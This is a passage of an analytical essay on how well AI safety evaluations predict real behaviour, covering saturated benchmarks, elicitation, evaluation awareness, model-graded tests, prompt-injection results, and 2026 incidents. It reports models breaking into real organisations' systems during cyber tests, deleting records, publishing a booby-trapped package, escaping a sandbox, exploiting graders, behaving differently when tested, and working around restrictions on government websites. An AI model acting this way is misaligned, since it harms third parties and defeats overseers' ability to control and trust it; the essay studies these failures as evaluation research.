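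Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold, but wants Anthropic to state in advance what result would cross it. That is reasonable, because if each model is only slightly better than the last and the company compares it only with its predecessor, it may never see an improvement large enough to act on. Anthropic recognised this danger in its Opus 4.6 card, where it compared gradual change to boiling a frog and declined to draw a strong conclusion from one of its own biology tests.

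### Harder tests and honest alarms

The simplest answer to saturation is a harder test, and Microsoft has a rule to prefer benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. But scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one, so a developer may lose sight of the trend just as it becomes important. Running the same model on both versions avoids this. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as intended, and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the model's published system card.

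Harder tests may not last long in cybersecurity. In February, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests and that it could no longer use them to track progress. The model solved nearly every task in one of them, Cybench, when it had 30 tries at each. (Allowing many tries is the cautious choice on a test of a dangerous ability, because the model has to fail all 30 before anyone feels reassured.)

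*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July a founder of the security firm Armadin was calling the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". His firm's AI agents had beaten every one within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven attacks as a service, so it benefits from this claim, but the developers' own results suggest the same thing. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

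The 42.4% leaves room to measure further progress, but OpenAI rightly didn't take it as reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra reaches the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on the assumption that it has this ability. Saturated tests create little misplaced confidence when a developer responds by treating the ability as present, although the protections then need their own tests.

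Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 contains a less clear-cut case. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of the model with reduced safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appears saturated and uses a simulation. The simulation is a good reason to doubt that the result would carry over to real people. Saturation is a reason to doubt the score's precision, but since the score is already in the worrying range, it is no reason to think the model's true ability is lower.

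### When outside testers run out of tests

Independent testers face the same shortage with fewer resources. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved too many tasks for METR to set a limit, including some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the mistakes it had seen, the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

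METR (2026) relied primarily on Anthropic's own information and on background knowledge of earlier models when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten working days. One was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which has no maximum score. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up, based largely on the same contest and on more information from Anthropic.

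An outside assessment of this kind is still useful, because METR can ask awkward questions and notice inconsistent answers. But if Anthropic overlooked something in its own benchmarks, METR would probably overlook it too.

Deeper access can partly make up for the missing tests. For its review of the August risk report, METR saw a private version and extensive internal data. Anthropic's rights over the text had also narrowed since the spring, from a general veto to a right to redact non-public information. METR could tell readers whether any of its findings depended on the redacted material.

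## Whether AI test results predict behaviour outside the test

Harder tests and deeper access make scores more informative, but a release committee wants to know how a model will behave with real users and attackers. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But real tasks don't come from a standardised set, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in pre-release tests and in use.

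AI test results can differ from behaviour outside the test partly because of problems with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people think it measures. A result may not carry over because the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model recognised the test and behaved differently, or a closely related model did the grading.

### Better tools, higher scores

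Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability during a test. The best-documented case of weak elicitation is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta gave each model the full code of a small program with a flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Meta concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it.

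Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was unrealistically difficult, because human experts find such flaws by trying an idea, watching what happens and trying again. They let the models reason at length and gave them a debugger, a tool for browsing code and a way to run short scripts. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on Meta's buffer overflow tests, which involve programs that write more data than a memory area can hold. The table shows the results when Glazunov and Brand reran those tests.

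| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests | One try | Ten tries | Twenty tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra tries alone raised the score only to 0.20, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the reasoning. The prompt's wording also affected scores. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with tools and twenty tries, and up to 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

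Better elicitation can also raise a score by exploiting mistakes in the test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a harder set of programs, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. When they removed the flaw, the score fell to 0.55.

They didn't think the models were dangerous. They thought the tools still needed to improve substantially before making much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right, but its test was poor evidence for it, because a much more capable model could also have scored badly under those conditions.

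### The comparisons of 2025

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the site AI Lab Watch, used this result and two others to argue that developers underestimate their models. Its author calls the examples cherry-picked, so they show that elicitation can matter a great deal, but not how much it usually does.

One example uses RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which an expert's solution scores 1. According to the post, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the model usually called Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. In the Sonnet 3.7 system card, Anthropic says the newer model's score (0.2386 before rounding) came from four tasks in a modified version of the benchmark, and warns that infrastructure differences make its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's.

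The post assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but the modified tasks could explain some of the difference. Even if elicitation accounted for only half of the 0.30 gap, its effect would be 0.15, five times the 0.03 difference between the two models, which Anthropic attributed to noise. Someone comparing scores from different testers could easily conclude that one model is better when it was only tested with a better set-up.

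The post's other example is Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability at the time. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Eight attempts would be enough to produce that rise if the score were a chance of success and the attempts were independent. The higher score is the better guide for people who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, while the lower one is closer for someone who has to rely on the first answer.

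### Elicitation since then

Developers were already taking some precautions in early 2025. Anthropic also ran its hacking tests of Sonnet 3.7 on a version without the usual safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's ability, and allowed up to 30 tries on some tasks. Its single RE-Bench score suggests that the effort varied between tests.

By May 2026, Anthropic was also checking whether its models held back on tests of dangerous abilities. For Claude Opus 4.8, it had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review 780 test transcripts for refusals or deliberately poor work. Researchers read the five it flagged and found no clear sign of deliberate underperformance. This is useful evidence about refusals, but it doesn't show what Opus 4.8 would have achieved with better tools.

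Outside companies continued to find more ability with more elaborate systems. In August 2025, XBOW (2025), which sells automated security testing, reported that its system had brought out hacking abilities in GPT-5 "that were not apparent in isolated tests". The system used a central coordinator to direct several AI agents. Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, concluded in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that GPT-5 fell short of being a dependable tool for attackers. Both companies could be right, since Irregular was describing the model and XBOW was describing a product built around it. OpenAI had warned that its own results were likely to be "lower bounds". XBOW's commercial interest calls for some caution about its claim, but attackers can also build systems around a model.

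A test result also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, reports that in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5's performance was still improving after 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). If so, a wealthier attacker could get further with the model than the test score shows. More computing doesn't overcome every obstacle, though. The same model failed every run in a simulated industrial control system.

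Some tests have become much more realistic. Irregular's newest suite uses ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the model isn't told where to look, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Meta's programs, by contrast, always contained a flaw. Many security researchers would still want more realism. David Slater, the Armadin founder who called the public cyber benchmarks useless, said testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

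### How well Opus 4.8 recognises a test

Better tools cannot fix a test of good behaviour if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model, when asked, reliably distinguished the institute's tests from real use. It was 79% accurate at the harder task of distinguishing real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. Mythos Preview had the same score, and the older Opus 4.7 scored 68%.

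Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. The table shows how much misbehaviour testers would see at different levels of classification accuracy.

| Sessions the model classifies correctly | Misbehaviour in real use | Misbehaviour in tests | Independent tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
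| 50% (guessing) | 0.50% | 0.50% | About 600 |
| 79% | 0.79% | 0.21% | About 1,400 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

At 79%, the tests would show about a quarter of the true rate, and a large test could still detect the misbehaviour. At 99%, they would show about a hundredth. Synthetic copies of real tasks are therefore much more useful than obviously artificial tests, even if the model often recognises them.

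The institute's results don't show that Opus 4.8 uses its judgment in this way. The model never spontaneously sabotaged the safety research it was working on, and in only 26.3% of runs in the main sabotage test did it mention, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The institute advised interpreting its results with caution, partly because of evaluation awareness.

Anthropic also asked the model to rate how likely each transcript in a sample was to be synthetic. The model easily separated fully simulated conversations from 89 real sessions of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic found this "concerning", because it had put unusual effort into making the simulations realistic and relies on them to predict behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company suspects that text written by language models contains stylistic clues that are hard to remove.

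### Suppressing the signs of awareness

If the model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its behaviour should get worse when researchers suppress that recognition. To test this, Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned testing with its activity on similar prompts that didn't, and found a pattern associated with awareness of being tested. Researchers then reduced that pattern while the model worked through 200 scenarios. They did the same for two related patterns, one associated with monitoring and the other with behaving differently when unobserved.

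All three interventions made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. It more often deceived users, omitted important facts and helped with misuse. Behaviours that had almost never occurred, such as seeking power, remained rare.

As a comparison, Anthropic also suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. This made the model behave worse too, though by less. Suppressing one of these patterns reduced the model's talk of testing about as much as suppressing the testing-related patterns did. Every intervention also lowered the quality of the model's output somewhat. Part of the bad behaviour could therefore have come from disrupting the model in general.

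Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may "modestly increase" the model's honesty and thoroughness, and finds the small size of the effect somewhat reassuring. The result is less reassuring than it seems, because if removing awareness caused the change in behaviour, some of the model's good behaviour depends on knowing it is being tested. If general disruption caused the change instead, the experiment shows little about awareness, including whether it is harmless.

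The result is still mildly reassuring. If the method really removed the model's awareness of being tested, a model that was hiding serious misconduct during tests should have behaved much worse. Anthropic also chose scenarios in which the model was somewhat more likely than usual to mention testing, so the average effect across all its tests is probably smaller. The company ran these experiments on an earlier version of Opus 4.8 and expects the released version to be similar.

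In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model also wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. An experimental tool that translates the model's internal activity into words found unprompted, unspoken awareness of grading in around 5% of the episodes sampled. Most of this awareness may be harmless. The tool indicated that the model seemed to be exploiting the grader in 0.5% of episodes.

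The 0.5% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with the 0.1%. Anthropic doesn't trust the tool to give precise rates, and the 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. But if the figures are roughly right, a reviewer who reads only the model's written reasoning could miss most of the exploitation. Anthropic saw no clear written cases in the final model, which is good evidence that the model stopped writing such thoughts down but weaker evidence that it stopped having them.

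### Models that grade their relatives

Claude models did much of the assessment of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and graded a test of how well the new model followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without its usual safety training helped run the main behavioural tests.

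Using models this way lets Anthropic examine far more material than people could read. The main tests alone consisted of about 2,600 investigations, many with dozens of conversations. But Anthropic trained both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, in similar ways, so they may share mistaken ideas about what counts as good behaviour and miss the same problems.

Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution grades "may inherit that model's biases", but doesn't think they explain much of Opus 4.8's strong performance. It cites an experiment in which models graded transcripts written by a small Claude model. Researchers sometimes told the grader that the author was Claude and sometimes that it was another company's AI. Opus 4.8 gave Claude no measurable advantage, while Opus 4.7 showed a small but statistically significant bias of up to 0.4 points out of ten.

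The result for Opus 4.7 is the relevant one because that model graded the constitution test. But favouritism towards Claude can't explain why Opus 4.8 did so well, because all the models compared were Claudes and would have benefited about equally. A shared blind spot could explain it, but the experiment wasn't designed to find one, since it changed only the name on the transcript. If both models treat a certain kind of evasive answer as honest, Opus 4.7 will grade it highly whatever name is on the transcript.

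The UK institute and the non-profit Meridian Labs produced better evidence by running Petri, a public testing tool. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each graded the same transcripts, and Opus 4.8 scored as the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures. A blind spot peculiar to Claude would have affected this result much less. However, Anthropic reports only the three judges' average scores, so readers can't see how much the judges disagreed. Petri also has about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's own tests and simulates all the users and tools, which may make it easier for models to recognise that they are being tested.

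Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to check a near-final draft of the alignment section against the company's internal discussions. The model wrote that the draft was "broadly accurate and candid", but that Anthropic had not tested specifically for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed and published the criticism. A relative of the tested model can evidently find real gaps, although its approval is less informative than a human outsider's would be.

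### When the verdict goes further than the measurements

Readers know about these weaknesses largely because Anthropic disclosed them. The weaknesses suggest that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though none of them shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. One such verdict concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack a model working for someone else. In its summary, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 is somewhat less resistant than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but that safeguards close the gap "in practice".

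The tests support this for web browsers but not for computer use, where the model operates a whole desktop. The table gives results with safeguards on and with the model allowed to reason before it acts.

| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer use, 200 attempts each | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts each | 16 of 129 | 5 of 129 |

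The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, and a difference as large as the one it found would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the decline is likely but not certain. In the browser test, professional attackers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. Some of Opus 4.8's apparent advantage may come from this reuse.

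Anthropic also relied on a comparison when it decided not to write a new risk report, judging that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The company had meanwhile reworded its threshold for new biological weapons, so a reader who considers the new wording stricter can't tell from that judgment whether Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold.

### The same model in an app and through an API

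Testers usually reach a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while most people use an app. The app adds hidden instructions and moderation, and can often search the web. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the app, with and without search. They asked each question three times in every condition, which produced 4,812 responses. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a broader safety test.

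| Correct answers | BBQ | SafetyBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API, no search | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| App, no search | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| API, with search | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| App, with search | 75.9% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every comparison. On SafetyBench, it raised the API's share of wrong answers from 11.5% to 19.4% and moved the app ahead of the API. A developer who tested only the API without search would have published the highest figure in each column, for a version that no user of the app had.

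The choice between app and API affected the model's answers less than its sources. Without search, the API and the app gave different answers to a BBQ question 13% of the time, but two runs through the API differed 8.9% of the time and two runs through the app 10%, so most of the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs. By contrast, only 4% of the web pages that the model cited for a typical question appeared through both routes.

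Encarnación and colleagues also observed that the model would refuse a question on one run and answer it on another. They argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. That may be true, but their evidence is thin, because they saw only six refusals, all to bias-test questions about age, religion and race rather than to requests for dangerous help. More broadly, a correct answer to a multiple-choice question shows that a model can identify the safe option, but the model may not choose that option when a user asks for help with something harmful.

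### Tests built from real use

Anthropic has found a promising way to make its tests more realistic. In some tests, the model continues a real session from the company's internal use of Claude Code, with working tools on an isolated computer. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had much more trouble telling these tests from real sessions than it did with simulated conversations. However, most of each transcript was genuine, so the few artificial turns at the end may not have been enough to change the model's rating. A model could also have given false ratings to hide its awareness of being tested.

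Measurements of internal activity don't depend on the model's honesty. They also gave the most lifelike results for tests that were based on real sessions, with another model simulating the user and the tools. About 30% of these tests showed no more sign of awareness of being tested than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the tests were indistinguishable from real use.

A test that is hard to recognise doesn't necessarily predict behaviour, but there is some evidence that Anthropic's tests did. They indicated that Opus 4.8 was less reckless than Opus 4.7. When Anthropic monitored use inside the company, it also saw Opus 4.8 get around restrictions less often, except for limits on network requests, where the two models were similar. This agreement is encouraging, although the monitored traffic included some tests. The agreement is also about which model behaves better,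 which is easier to predict than how often a model will misbehave.

The results for overconfidence were less consistent. Opus 4.8 was more than ten times better than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's overconfidence test, yet people who tried the model before release complained that it was overconfident and argumentative about facts. The test asked for the exact command to run a program the model had never seen, and a model can learn to admit ignorance in that situation but still argue with a user about history.

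## What AI incidents revealed about earlier safety verdicts

People complained about Opus 4.8 before its release, so Anthropic could still weigh their complaints against its test scores. OpenAI had a similar choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trusted the scores and released the update, then had to withdraw it within days.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

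The update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this did them no good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well in the company's standard behaviour tests before release. The small group of users who received it in an A/B test, which compares reactions to the new and old versions, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it.

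OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even in a few days the update could have reached many of them.

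The A/B test may have been worse than useless for finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. If people reward agreeable answers, a sycophantic model should do better on such a test than an honest one. Suppose 90% of sycophantic updates would pass, but only 60% of other updates would. A pass should then raise the estimated probability of sycophancy from 10% to about 14%.

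OpenAI now says releasing the update was the wrong call. That is easier to see in hindsight, because testers may have had similar vague doubts about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### Test machines that were online

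Users could see flattery for themselves, but Anthropic's incidents of 2026 stayed hidden for months. They happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret piece of data. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, to measure what the models could do, and told the models that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the connection open. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents:

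- In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.
- In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.
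- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the three incidents to April. The company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and found all three the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an earlier incident, from January, about seven months after it happened.

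| What Anthropic relied on | What it found later |
| --- | --- |
| Test machines had no internet access | The connection was open |
| Reviews of transcripts would reveal trouble | Automated reviews generally covered only a sample, after the test |
| Audits before release would reveal severe misbehaviour | The audits gave no warning of it |
| A search of 141,006 test runs would find the incidents | The search missed the transcripts that held the January incident |

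Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Sampling transcripts added little. If the automated reviews covered a random 1% of transcripts (an invented share), they would have about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs behind these four incidents. Before July, the absence of known incidents was therefore very weak evidence that none had occurred.

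Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most of this work had resumed. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

### An explanation that lasted six weeks

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and admitted that it had made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

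Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in its run, it noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it reasoned that the machines' 2026 date had to be fake. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs of reality, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In the July post, Anthropic also took comfort from the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped by itself. But when researchers later replayed the run repeatedly from the moment it stopped, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time.

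The audits before release had missed all this because none had included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for giving up. The version without that practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a possible warning, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and is now reasonably confident that dropping the practice tasks was a mistake.

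As with GPT-4o, people's preference for a model outweighed a weak sign that something was wrong. A difference within normal variation doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, because the test may be too imprecise to tell them apart.

The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that a better-sealed test environment wouldn't have solved the whole problem. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access for a similar exercise, which also ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

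### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had published three ratings of the danger from misaligned models by the end of that summer. In February, it called the risk that Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage "very low but not negligible". An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems, but nobody at the company knew. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation, but didn't consider them a significant danger for a model of that ability.

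The August report raised the rating to "low". Anthropic based the assessment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known kinds of misalignment is low. It listed as a limitation that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which describes the incidents quite well.

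In the September system card, Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. The formula from Ord and colleagues supports this decision. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the safety argument is sound and 1% if it has a serious flaw. If the incidents raise the chance of such a flaw from 1% to 5%, the overall risk rises from about 0.02% to about 0.06%, although the argument hasn't changed.

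Anthropic published both the August report and the September card before it had finished assessing the incidents, so neither could take full account of the findings about Mythos 5. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating from outside Anthropic but had limited means of testing it. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

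The August report also disclosed a gap in a different control, the bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these exchanges for eleven months. The 133 million is a count of uses, so we can't tell from it how many were harmful, if any.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but that the company wasn't slowing development broadly.

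### Ordinary tasks on real websites

The summer's incidents all came from hacking exercises, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case that suggest Claude can also disregard limits in ordinary work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States.

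Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the summer's and calls their real-world impact "minimal". It notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, notes that the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches and form-filling. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures were in place.

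### The escape at OpenAI

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search was more technically impressive than any of Anthropic's own. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking the environment's configuration would have exposed Anthropic's problem but probably not OpenAI's, because nobody knew about the flaw.

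OpenAI's own report acknowledges that the company had an earlier warning, according to Casar (2026), a letter from a member of the US Congress to Anthropic's chief executive. An internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI later quarantined the main model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping.

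### The lawsuits over Grok

Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits on 23 November 2026 over the chatbot Grok, whose makers now belong to SpaceX. The states allege that the companies told people their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. No court has ruled on these claims. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) lists the statements that Oregon challenges, including a "zero tolerance" rule on child sexual exploitation, a model card describing safeguards meant to refuse requests for such material, and a post in which Elon Musk said he knew of no nude images of minors made by Grok.

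A non-profit estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, but did not assess consent. If the estimate is roughly right, the safeguards let through a very large amount of sexual material, though the estimate doesn't show how much of it was unlawful. The model card could still be literally true, since a safeguard meant to refuse certain requests can be in place and often fail. A spokesperson said the company acts against accounts and notifies police when users try to defeat its safeguards.

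Virginia alleges only misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design. Courts can fine the companies up to $25,000 per wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. If either case proceeds far enough, it may reveal what the companies knew about their safeguards when they described them.

### How far the verdicts outran the evidence

In a letter criticizing Anthropic, Casar points out that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. This is a strong point because the company started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar also objects that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim that its normal safeguards would have stopped the attacks.

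Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and tested several safeguards on the first three incidents it found. The filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. The filter results support Anthropic's claim about the filters, though Anthropic ran the tests itself.

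The damage has been small so far, but Anthropic can't take much credit for that in the PyPI case, where the registry's own security system removed the package in under an hour. If the registry had been slower, more systems would probably have installed it. People who treat the outcome as a success would be making the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley found with near misses.

A better defence is that Anthropic searched thoroughly after finding the January incident. It searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This suggests that it catches at least 47% of such incidents (a 95% lower confidence limit), and perhaps far more. But the known incidents may have been easier to find than unknown ones, because the searchers knew what they looked like.

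Developers can also say that a company should revise its verdict when it learns something new. A company that punished itself for every revision would soon stop making them. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Still, one revision can't show whether the ratings are well calibrated. That would take a record of many verdicts scored against later events.

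The incidents showed that Anthropic's confidence in particular controls, above all the sealed test environment, was misplaced, and that its audits could miss severe misbehaviour. They don't refute its overall rating of "very low", because that rating was about catastrophes and none occurred.

### Incidents and the number of uses

Neither side can settle the argument by counting incidents, because a count means little without the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. The rate of serious misconduct varies enormously with the runs included:

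| Runs examined | Runs with serious misconduct | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's widest search, about 481 million transcripts | 7 | 0.0000015% |
| Anthropic's first search, 141,006 cyber test runs | 6 | 0.004% |
| UK AI Security Institute's exercise with Mythos 5, 43 runs | 9 | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with Mythos 5, 150 runs | about 123 | 82% |

None of these figures is the rate in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably involved neither a hacking task nor an open connection, so including them mainly lowers the rate. The 82% is inflated because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the model correctly concluded that the exercise was simulated. The institute's 21% comes from runs with real internet access, but there were only 43 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

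A low rate can also include many events. In the September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company. At a rate just below that limit, 10 million responses could include nearly 1,000 cases.

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone detects and reports

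Suppose one developer's agents run a million sessions and cause an incident in one of every 100,000. The developer detects and reports 80% of these incidents, so it reports eight. A second developer's agents run 200,000 sessions and cause an incident in one of every 10,000, but it detects and reports only 20% of them, so it reports four. The second developer appears twice as safe, although its agents cause incidents ten times as often per session. Both companies could easily publish the number of sessions, but neither can tell from its incident log alone what share of its incidents it detects.

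## How to measure what a control misses

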